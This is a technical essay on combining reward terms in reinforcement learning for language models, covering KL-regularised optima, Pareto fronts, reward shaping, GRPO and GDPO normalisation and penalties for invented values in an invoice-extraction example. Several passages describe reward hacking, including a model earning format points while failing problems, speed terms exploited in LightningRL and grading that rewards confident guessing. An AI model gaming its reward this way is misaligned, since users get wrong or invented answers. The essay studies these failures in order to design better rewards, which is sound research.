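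E[R] − β·KL(π‖π0), where KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))

and the sum runs over all outputs y. The number β is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the price of moving away from the starting distribution.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

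R(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

The optimal policy therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. This form has long been known in statistical physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

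For two outputs a and b, the odds of a over b change by the factor exp((R(a) − R(b))/β). With unit weights, the record with the invented order number scores 0.5 higher than the correct record that lacks a wrapper. This difference multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, at β = 0.5 and by e⁵, about 148, at β = 0.1. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. The optimum now depends on the overall size of the weights as well as the trade-off ratios, because that size determines how far the policy moves from its starting point.

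The table shows the optimal policies for a starting model that can produce only the five invoice outputs. The starting probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Output | Start | Weights 1, 1, 1, 1, β = 0.5 | Weights 1, 1, 1, 1, β = 0.1 | Weights 4, 1, 0.5, 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully right | 2% | 9.8% | 91.1% | 10.5% |
| 2. Right values, no wrapper | 40% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 77.3% |
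| 3. Invented order number | 28% | 50.7% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| 4. Every field null | 10% | 11.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5. Does not parse | 20% | 1.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The starting model gets all four values right 42% of the time, counting outputs 1 and 2 together. With unit weights and β = 0.5, the optimal policy has a higher average reward but gets all four right only 36.5% of the time. With the second set of weights and the same β, it gets all four right 87.8% of the time.

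With unit weights and β = 0.1, the optimal policy mostly produces the fully right record, even though the starting model rarely does. Multiplying all the unit weights by five and leaving β at 0.5 would give the same column. But the improvement depends on the starting model producing the right record at least occasionally. As β approaches 0, the policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward among those the starting model can produce. If the starting model never produced the fully right record, the optimal policy for unit weights and β = 0.1 would produce the invented order number 96% of the time.

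The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but many runs stop far short of that. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using agents in synthetic environments, uses a β of 0.001 and at most 96 optimisation steps. At that β, the formula implies that a lead of 0.5 would multiply the odds by e⁵⁰⁰, a number with 218 digits. The usual form of GRPO also standardises rewards within each group, which may change their scale before they reach the optimiser.

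A small β can also reduce output variety. With a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, so a correct record and an empty one keep their original relative odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model often cannot represent this ideal distribution. Repeating one valid output may be an easier way to reach near-perfect validity, and with a small β the gain in validity outweighs the lost variety. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

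### The Pareto front

When no output is best on every term, the candidates worth considering are those that cannot improve on one term without losing on another. They form the Pareto front. Suppose an invoice model can write notes before its record, and that longer notes make the record more accurate but the output less compact. The reward adds a compactness term C with weight wc to the accuracy term. The model can answer in five styles, with these scores:

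| Style | Accuracy | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| One-line note | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Short reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Repetitive reasoning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Long reasoning | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Repetitive reasoning is both less accurate and less compact than short reasoning, so it is not on the Pareto front. The other four styles are on the front because each is more accurate than every more compact style.

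Let r be wc/wa. Long reasoning has the highest weighted sum when r is below 0.2, short reasoning when r is between 0.2 and 0.6, and no notes when r is above 0.6. The one-line note never has the highest sum, because it scores higher than no notes only when r is below 0.4 and higher than short reasoning only when r is above 0.8.

A graph of accuracy against compactness explains the gap. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards, at the same slope, until it touches the last available point. The one-line note lies inside the convex hull, the region enclosed by straight lines between the outermost points, so whatever the weights, some other point has a higher sum.

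Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, examined this weakness for optimisation problems in general. For reinforcement learning, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, show that scalarisation, which converts several objectives into one number, is fundamentally limited as a way to find policies on the front. They recommend systems that produce a set of policies along the front instead. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared several newer algorithms in environments with discrete actions and report that scalarisation functions often fail to approximate the front accurately.

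*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* makes explicit that the limit applies to deterministic policies, which always give the same output for a prompt. A policy that chooses at random can fill the gap on average. If it writes no notes two-thirds of the time and short reasoning one-third of the time, its average accuracy is 0.68, the same as the one-line note's, and its average compactness is 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the one-line note.

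Suppose the next program needs an accuracy of at least 0.65 and a compactness of at least 0.75 on every invoice. The mixture meets both requirements on average, but none of its individual outputs does, because the outputs without notes are too inaccurate and those with short reasoning are too long. The weighted sum doesn't favour this particular mixture either, because every mixture of the two styles has the same reward at r = 0.6, and one of the pure styles has a higher reward at any other ratio.

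A designer can therefore change a weight over a wide range with no effect, until a small further change has a large one. Raising r from 0.25 to 0.55 leaves short reasoning in first place, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 moves first place from short reasoning to no notes, and accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.60.

A penalty for drift makes the change more gradual. With wa = 1 and r = 0.6, the one-line note scores only 0.04 less than either neighbour. If each style is treated as a single output and β is 0.1, the note's odds against either neighbour fall to about 67% of their starting value. The trained model will still write such notes if the starting model often did, but the reward gives them no advantage.

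### Whether one number can express what is wanted

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward. Their hypothesis is much broader than a claim about how to combine scores, but they assume that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent a wide range of goals. They write that it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk and trade-offs over time.

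The best argument Silver and colleagues give for a single goal is that it determines how abilities should fit together. Earlier Go programs treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and combining them proved very difficult. DeepMind's AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned to balance influence against territory without a term for either. Silver and colleagues also argue that a method for maximising reward in general will cover special cases, such as problems with several objectives, whereas a specialised method usually does not generalise.

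Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that Silver and colleagues have the general and special cases reversed, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They argue that no linear weighting can select some solutions, and that no single number can represent goals with a strict order of priority. They also argue that when people change their minds about a trade-off, a system that has learned about each objective separately can adopt the new one almost at once, while a system that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting. When something goes wrong, separate scores can also show which objective the system gave up and what a different trade-off would have produced.

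The argument from the Pareto front is decisive against weighted sums but not against scalar rewards in general. In the example above, a reward equal to the lower of a style's two scores is 0.60 for no notes, 0.68 for the one-line note, 0.60 for short reasoning and 0.10 for long reasoning. If each style has the same scores on every invoice, this reward selects the one-line note, which no weighted sum can do. Gates and products also produce scalar rewards. A designer who cannot get the desired output from any set of weights can change how the scores are combined before giving up on a scalar reward.

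Strict priorities are harder to judge. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable, meaning they have no common ranking, or incommensurable, meaning no amount of one makes up for a loss on the other. For a single invoice, a weighted sum can imitate the second case because accuracy changes in steps of 0.25. If wf is below 0.25·wa, no gain in format can make up for a wrong field. Over thousands of invoices, however, two policies may differ in average accuracy by only 0.0001. The weighted sum will then favour the less accurate policy if its format is much better, while a strict priority for accuracy would favour the more accurate one.

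*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies exactly which conditions a goal must meet for a single scalar reward to express it, but neither affirms nor rejects the claim that a scalar can express every goal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that rewards depending only on the current step cannot express most tasks with several objectives. This restriction is less severe for structured outputs, because at the last step the scorer can read the whole record and apply any rule to it. The remaining limits concern goals about many outputs together, such as keeping the error rate low for the supplier whose invoices are hardest to read.

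In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They accept that a policy's value to a user is ultimately a single number, but argue that it may be impossible or undesirable to fix the formula for that number before training. This seems the most useful view for composite rewards. An accounts department with stable needs can do well with a single combined reward, but a supplier of invoice software whose customers disagree about how heavily to penalise an empty field has good reason to keep the terms separate or train several policies.

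### Whether a format bonus only speeds learning

A format bonus can help in one task and change the optimum in another, although designers often regard it as a temporary aid that doesn't affect what the policy learns. *Agent World Model* provides good evidence that a bonus can help. Agents rewarded for correct format at each step quickly stopped making format errors, and the average time per attempt fell by about 27%. Without the reward, the error rate stayed above 20% even after 50 optimisation steps, and the share of completed tasks levelled off below 40%.

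*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) works out when an added reward is certain to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides of the same title show how a bonus can change it, using the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, riding in circles earns more than arriving, because a step in the wrong direction still loses only 1 point. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

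The remedy is to charge for each step back as much as the program pays for the step forward. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a factor of at most 1 by which later rewards count less. Riding in a circle then earns nothing extra when γ is 1, because the bicycle returns to the potential it started with.

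For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each new token leads to the next state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so almost everything cancels:

shaped total = original total + γᴺ·Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

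The starting state is the prompt, which is the same for every output in a comparison, so its potential cannot change their ranking. The final state is the finished output, so its potential can vary from one output to another. Grześ concludes that the potential of every final state must be 0. The extra rewards then add the same amount to every possible output, so the best output stays the best.

A bonus for a property of the finished output cannot meet this condition, because it adds wf to outputs with the wrapper and nothing to outputs without it, whereas potential-based shaping must add the same total to both. To write the bonus as a potential, we would have to give finished outputs with a wrapper a potential of wf, which Grześ rules out. The same reasoning applies to length. *Length Value Model* (2026) observes that a direct length penalty changes the objective, while potential-based shaping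 only redistributes the learning signal over the tokens.

In an example from Grześ, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Their shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the zero-reward state scores higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Similarly, the empty invoice record scores higher than the correct record that has no wrapper because its bonus at the end is larger than its loss of accuracy.

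With a proper potential, the program could add 1 point when the opening tag appears and subtract it when the output ends. With the other weights at 1, outputs 1 and 2 would then both score 2, ahead of 1.5 for the invented order number and 1.25 for the empty record. The wrapper would no longer distort the ranking, but the total reward would also not favour a record with a wrapper over one without. A designer who wants the wrapper in the finished output has to reward it there, and that reward can then outweigh another term.

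Shaping also needs a training method that credits individual steps. If GRPO compares only whole outputs, shaping adds the same constant to each output's reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it. For a tool-using language model, *TACO* (2026) bases the potential on the reward for an answer probed at each stage. Because it applies the signal to groups of whole attempts and normalises it, the paper cites the theorem as support for the design but does not claim a guarantee.

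Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that estimate the value of each action, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting with better estimates. In this sense, the shaping bonus only speeds learning. But a bonus for the finished output remains in the reward after the learner's initial estimates no longer matter.

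Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task, though many bonuses do no harm in a particular case. Ye and colleagues supply this extra knowledge by assuming that a policy can forecast as well as possible while passing every format check. The same assumption is plausible for the agents in *Agent World Model*, because an incorrectly formatted tool call is an invalid action, so correct format serves the task itself.

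The assumption is least helpful early in training, when right answers are rare but the policy can still earn the format bonus easily. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned format points while failing the actual problems, and recommends rewarding format only when the answer is right. In the invoice example, this rule puts the records in the correct order even with equal weights. The fully right record keeps its 3 points and the correct record without a wrapper keeps its 2, while the record with the invented number falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and the empty record from 2.25 to 1.25.

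## How training changes the influence of each weight

In the usual form of GRPO, the training program computes an output's advantage from the totals in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, puts all groups on the same scale. It also changes the effect of the weights, because the standard deviation depends on them.

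### What the division removes

Suppose the program samples two outputs with totals of 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. With totals of 0 and 2, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by the number of outputs, n. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead and get −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases.) In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat this as a loss of information. If the reward is the sum of two pass-or-fail terms and the other output fails both, an output gets the same advantage whether it passes one term or two.

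In the previous section's drift-penalised objective, doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. Once the program standardises the rewards, doubling all the weights no longer changes the advantages, which depend only on the ratios between the weights.

If all the outputs get the same score on a term, that term contributes nothing, whatever its weight, because it changes neither the distances from the mean nor the standard deviation.

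When outputs in a group score differently on one term, a large weight on that term can leave the others with little influence. The validity weight adds the same amount to the total of each of the four valid invoice outputs, so the differences between their totals stay the same. The differences between their advantages shrink as the weight grows, because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. With equal weights, the fully correct record has an advantage of 1.28 and the empty record 0.15. Raising the validity weight to 100 increases the standard deviation from 0.66 to about 40. All four valid records then have an advantage of about 0.5, and the unparseable output has −2. The correct record still earns 0.75 more reward than the empty one, but its advantage is only 0.02 higher, so the policy would learn almost nothing from this group about which valid record is best.

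### How one term can dominate a group

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, shows how much each term contributes to the spread of the totals. For accuracy and format,

Var(R) = wa²·Var(A) + wf²·Var(F) + 2·wa·wf·Cov(A, F)

Suppose a group has eight outputs for a longer invoice with 20 fields. Half have the wrapper. Independently, half get 17 fields right and half get 15. With both weights at 1, the scores are as follows.

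| Outputs | Format | Accuracy | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.09 |

The format score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the accuracy score 0.05. Their covariance is 0, so format accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 0.2525, or 99%. Format's lead over accuracy is smaller in the advantages, because variance squares each score's distance from the mean. The wrapper raises an output's advantage by 1.99, ten times as much as the 0.20 from two more correct fields. Accuracy would need a weight of 10 to have as much influence as format in this group.

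Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured a similar imbalance in the gradient, which determines how the optimiser changes the model. They trained models on mathematics problems without reference answers. One term, between 0 and 1, measured how many of the sampled answers agreed. The other measured how confident the model was in its tokens, on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. When they added the two terms before normalising, the confidence term dominated the gradient for each token by roughly an order of magnitude, and the agreement term had almost no effect. Accuracy on later tests also fell.

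Normalising each term separately and giving each a weight of 0.5 corrected the imbalance but did not by itself make training stable. Without a further penalty to preserve variety in the outputs, the policy still degenerated at around step 240.

Conflicting terms cause a different problem. If accurate outputs tend to lack the wrapper and wrapped outputs tend to be inaccurate, the two terms have negative covariance and the totals may lie close together. Totals between 1.00 and 1.02 can produce advantages as large as totals between 0 and 2. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that a standard deviation close to zero turns noise into disproportionately large advantages.

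### Normalising each term before adding

Liu and colleagues proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) in January 2026. It changes the order of the calculation:

1. For each term, subtract the group's mean score on that term and divide by the group's standard deviation on that term.
2. Multiply each result by the term's weight and add the results for each output.
3. Standardise these sums again over the whole batch, i.e., all the outputs for all the prompts in one training step.

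The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds terms. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

With two outputs and two pass-or-fail terms, GDPO distinguishes the cases that GRPO treats alike. The sums after the second step are −1 and +1 if the better output passes one more check than the other, and −2 and +2 if it passes two more. In the group of eight above, GDPO gives each term the same influence. An output with the wrapper and 17 correct fields gets +2, an output with neither gets −2, and the other outputs get 0.

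Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that plain GRPO cannot distinguish between combinations of scores that have the same total. They consider groups of at least three outputs in which every term varies. If the other outputs stay the same, an output's advantage depends on its separate scores only through their total, because the group's mean and standard deviation also depend only on the totals.

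Suppose one of four outputs is correct but has no wrapper, two have the wrapper but are wrong, and the last has neither. With equal weights, the first three each have a total reward of 1, and GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. GDPO gives the correct output 0.73 and each wrapped output 0.42 before the batch step, because a correct answer is rarer in this group than a wrapper.

GDPO doesn't always distinguish between outputs with equal totals. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three outputs, two of which pass only the first check and one only the second, and say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Each term's advantages are non-zero, but with equal weights they sum to zero for every output.

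The property that Ye and colleagues prove may also not be a defect. Two outputs with equal totals are equally good by the designer's own weights, so treating them alike is arguably correct. GDPO separates them based on the other outputs in the group. In the group of eight, the written weights make a wrapper worth as much as all 20 fields, while GDPO makes it worth as much as two. Most designers would prefer GDPO's trade-off here, but they did not choose it, and it would be different for another invoice.

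### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calls, using two small Qwen2.5 models. One reward term was 1 if the output had the required layout and 0 otherwise. The other scored the tool's name, its parameter names and their values on a scale from −3 to 3. They trained on 4,000 questions, sampled four outputs for each, and averaged the results of five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

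| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The improvement over GRPO is modest, especially for the larger model's format. The failure of GRPO without the division is more striking, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to instability. A possible explanation is that the division gives full-sized advantages to groups whose outputs differ only in format. Without it, those advantages are small compared with those from groups that differ in correctness, because the correctness term has a range six times as wide.

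The mathematics experiments used two pass-or-fail reward terms, one for a correct answer and the other for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29.8% of problems right on AIME, a difficult American school competition, and exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. After GRPO, accuracy was 23.1% and 10.8% of answers were too long. After GDPO, accuracy was almost unchanged at 29.4%, and 6.5% of answers were too long. A seven-billion-parameter model lost accuracy under both methods, falling from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO.

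Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. For programming problems, the researchers added a third term for code that runs without errors. On each of four benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point in the share of tests passed, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and kept to the length limit more often. Its advantage is clearer on the secondary terms than on correctness. On questions about images, Chen and colleagues found an average accuracy gain of 2% over GRPO.

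### When a small fault gets a large penalty

Dividing a term by its own standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of eight outputs pass a check, the eighth has an advantage of −√7, or −2.65, on that term, while the others have +0.38. (With n − 1 in the standard deviation, the eighth gets −2.47.) These values are the same whether the check deducts 1 point or 0.01. In a group of 16, a single failure gets −3.87. The designer's weight still applies afterwards, but any constant factor inside the term's formula cancels out.

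Plain GRPO does the same if the outputs agree on everything else. When eight invoice records are all correct and one lacks its wrapper, that record gets an advantage of −2.65 for any positive format weight. GDPO does this even when the other terms vary within the group. Training programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues say this stabilises a term that is nearly constant within a group. The constant prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal, but it makes no difference here, where the standard deviation is 0.33.

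The table shows the five invoice outputs with all four weights at 1. The GDPO figures are the sums before the batch step.

| Output | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 3 | 1.28 | 2.48 |
| Right values, no wrapper | 2 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Invented order number | 2.5 | 0.53 | −0.63 |
| Every field null | 2.25 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Does not parse | 1 | −1.73 | −2.48 |

Each of the terms for validity, format and invented content penalises exactly one output in this group, and GDPO gives that output −2 on that term. A missing wrapper is therefore penalised as heavily as an invented order number. The larger penalty for the invention helps, because it moves that record from second place to fourth. But the empty record moves up to second, because it has none of the three faults. Sensible weights are still needed when each term is normalised separately. With weights of 4, 1, 0.5 and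 1, GDPO ranks the outputs in the order the table lists them, as the weighted sum does.

It also does not help when a severe penalty is part of a term. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train models that turn recorded notes into short music programs. One term measures whether the program reproduces the notes, and the other measures whether people can easily read and edit it. A program that does not compile gets the same negative score on both.

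Suppose that seven of eight programs compile, and that for reproducing the notes two of them score 0.5, three score 0.6 and two score 0.7. Among those seven alone, the best and worst scores would be 2.65 standard deviations apart. If the eighth program fails to compile and scores −1 (a value assumed for this example), that difference shrinks to 0.37 standard deviations. As with the validity weight of 100, one broken output makes the differences among the usable ones hard to learn from. If compiling had its own term, the failure would not inflate the standard deviations of the other two terms, as long as the failed program received an average score on both.

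### Changing only the denominator

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted total, and so the designer's trade-offs, and replaces only the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The method starts from the fact that the variance of the total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of terms, including each term with itself. A term with a large scale can dominate this sum. In the paper's three-term example, a term only weakly related to the other two accounts for 91.1% of the variance.

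CorrGRPO, published in September 2026, uses correlations instead. A correlation (ρ) is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of both terms, so it always lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on scale:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / √(sum of ρ over all pairs of terms)

A term that doesn't vary within the group counts as 0 in the sum. The denominator is therefore 1 when one of eight outputs fails a check and all eight score the same on everything else. With a format weight of 0.1, a missing wrapper then gets only a small penalty, an advantage of about −0.09 instead of −2.65.

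CorrGRPO multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same positive number, which changes how much that group counts relative to the others in the batch. Hu and colleagues show that this leaves the direction of the group's gradient unchanged. The method does not rebalance the terms within a group, so in the group of eight with 20-field invoices, format would still account for 99% of the variance.

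It also doesn't resolve Liu and colleagues' original complaint. Two outputs scored on two pass-or-fail terms of weight 1 get advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. In the second case, the two terms are perfectly correlated, which doubles the denominator. Hu and colleagues consider this desirable for overlapping terms, because counting the same property twice should not double its influence.

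The denominator can also come close to zero. Suppose four outputs are correct but unwrapped and four are wrapped but wrong, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for format. The two terms have a correlation of −1, so the correlations add up to 0 and only the small constant in the published code remains in the denominator. The advantages would be about +250 and −250, where plain GRPO gives +1 and −1. Such exact opposition may be rare, but it is most likely when there are few terms and the groups are small.

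Hu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. The coding reward had seven terms, from correct syntax to speed, and the models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest model solved 15.8% of LeetCode problems at the first attempt after GRPO, 16.2% after GDPO and 24.1% after CorrGRPO. At all four model sizes, CorrGRPO had the highest average score across four coding benchmarks, 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO.

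The share of tool calls with every field correct rose from 63.4% to 67.6% for one model and by 1.4 points for each of two others. The test set has only 80 examples, so these gains amount to about one to three more correct calls. Gains on a second tool-calling benchmark, API-Bank, ranged from 1.1 to 3.9 points.

On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can complete a task while resisting malicious instructions, the combined usefulness and security score rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for the smallest model but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for the largest.

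These results favour CorrGRPO, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from the correlations. The main coding comparison includes neither GRPO without the division nor GRPO divided by a fixed number. Testing the fixed-number version would be especially useful, since CorrGRPO behaves similarly if the correlations barely change. Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO raised the LeetCode score from 16.2% to 17.1% but lowered the average over the four benchmarks from 48.9% to 48.2%.

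### Which terms the policy learns first

Early in training, an easy term can have more influence than its weight suggests because the hard term does not vary within most groups. Suppose a reward has one term for including the wrapper and another that gives 1 only to a fully correct record. The untrained policy from the first section gets one record in a hundred right, so most groups of 16 contain no correct record. If the policy includes the wrapper 30% of the time, nearly all of these groups contain outputs both with and without it. The wrapper term is then the only source of difference in reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation produces full-sized advantages however small that term's weight is.

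In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that can produce several tokens at once, using one reward term for correctness and one for speed. When every output in a group was wrong, speed determined the advantages, which often led to reward hacking. They therefore trained only on prompts for which at least one sampled output was correct and the outputs differed enough in speed.

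As the policy masters the easy term, outputs in the same group more often get the same score on it. If 99% of outputs have the wrapper, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no failure, and the format term adds no signal in those groups. More of the signal then comes from the terms that still vary, usually accuracy. This saturation is reversible, because the format term matters again as soon as the policy begins to drop the wrapper.

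In Hu and Wu's experiment with recipes, the validity score rose quickly over the first 100 training steps, and the content score rose more gradually from step 100 to step 250. They attribute this order to their weights, which favour syntax over content. They hypothesise that while most outputs are invalid, the gradient from validity is much larger than the gradient from correctness, so training has to fix the syntax first. They acknowledge that they did not plot the gradient sizes. The learning curve is consistent with the hypothesis, but it would look much the same if syntax were simply easier to learn.

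Other experiments suggest that a policy can learn one term before another even when their weights are equal. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, correctness and length had equal weights, yet the length score reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell at first and recovered later. *CorrGRPO* reports a coding run with equal weights for programs that execute and programs that pass every test. The share that executed levelled off between 92% and 96% after about 100 steps, while the share that passed every test kept rising, from about 36% to 54%. This order is partly unavoidable, because a program has to run before it can pass a test. The length limit has no such connection with correctness, so the mathematics runs are better evidence that ease alone can determine what the policy learns first.

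### Nominal weight and influence

The nominal weight is the number the designer writes into the reward. The term's influence can change during training, because in plain GRPO the typical size of its contribution to an advantage is

weight × standard deviation of the term / standard deviation of the total

In the group of five invoice outputs, the scores for accuracy, validity and format each have a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for invented content. With equal weights, the penalty for invented content therefore has about a quarter of the influence of the format bonus. This ratio changes as the policy invents values more or less often.

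The table shows format and accuracy at three stages of a hypothetical training run. It gives the share of the variance that comes from format, averaged over many groups and assuming the two terms are uncorrelated.

| Stage | Outputs with the wrapper | Standard deviation of format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Format's share, weights 1 and 1 | Format's share, accuracy 4 and format 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
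| Early | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 99% | 61% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 83% | 7% |
| Late | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.2% |

With the second set of weights, accuracy has eight times the nominal weight of format, but format still accounts for most of the variance at the start. By the last stage, format accounts for almost none of it, although neither weight has changed.

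## Penalties for invented content and the choice to leave a field empty

The ratio of the penalty for invented content to the weight for accuracy determines how likely a guess must be to be correct before it earns more reward on average than an empty field. For example, if a stain covers part of the total on a scanned invoice, the policy can guess the total or leave the field empty, and training will favour whichever earns more reward on average.

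### The guessing threshold

Let a right value earn wa, an invented value cost wh and an empty field earn nothing. If a guess has probability p of being right, filling the field earns on average

p·wa − (1 − p)·wh

This is more than nothing when

p > wh/(wa + wh)

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this Chow's threshold, after a rule Chow published in 1970. The threshold is 50% if the penalty equals the accuracy weight, 75% if it is three times as large and 90% if it is nine times as large. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than an empty field. In the invoice reward, each field makes up a quarter of both the accuracy score and the penalty, so the ratio of penalty to accuracy weight stays the same, and so does the threshold.

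Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this calculation to explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. They show that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. Letting a model consult documents does not solve the problem, because the grading still rewards a guess when the documents don't settle the answer. An extraction model graded this way is likewise rewarded for guessing when a stain on an invoice hides a value.

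"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test question state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% then carry penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If the prompt states the threshold, one model can score best at every threshold. If it doesn't, a model that abstains more often than another will score better under some penalties and worse under others. The proposal is for benchmarks, but a designer could train an invoice model the same way and let each customer set how confident the model should be before it fills in a field.

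### When empty may be the right value

The invoice in the example has no purchase-order number, so null is the right value and earns full credit for accuracy. Let e be the probability that null is right for a given field. Leaving the field empty then earns e·wa on average, and filling it pays only when

p > (wh + e·wa)/(wa + wh)

Suppose the box for the order number contains a faint mark. There is a 60% chance that the mark is a number and the policy reads it correctly, and a 40% chance that it is only a crease. If a correct value and a correct null each earn 1 and an invented value loses 1, filling the field earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and leaving it empty earns 0.4. The penalty raises the probability of a correct reading above which the policy should fill the field from 50% to about 67%. If the reward gave no credit for a correct null, leaving the field empty would earn 0, and the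 policy would do better to guess.

The size of the credit for a correct null also matters, and Wang and colleagues kept it modest. If it were only a quarter of wa, the threshold in this example would be 55%, and guessing would again have a higher expected reward than leaving the field empty.

Credit for a correct null can discourage guessing without any penalty. When wh is 0, the threshold equals e, so the policy should fill the field only if its guess is more likely to be right than null is. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) uses this kind of reward for questions about dates and periods. "No Answer" earns 1 if the question has no answer and 0 otherwise, and a wrong answer also earns 0.

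Such a reward gives the policy no reason to abstain when a value certainly exists but the policy cannot read it. Every invoice has a total, so null is never correct for that field, and the policy should always guess when the total is stained. Leaving the field empty is better only if the reward penalises wrong values or gives some credit for abstaining.

### When the empty record wins

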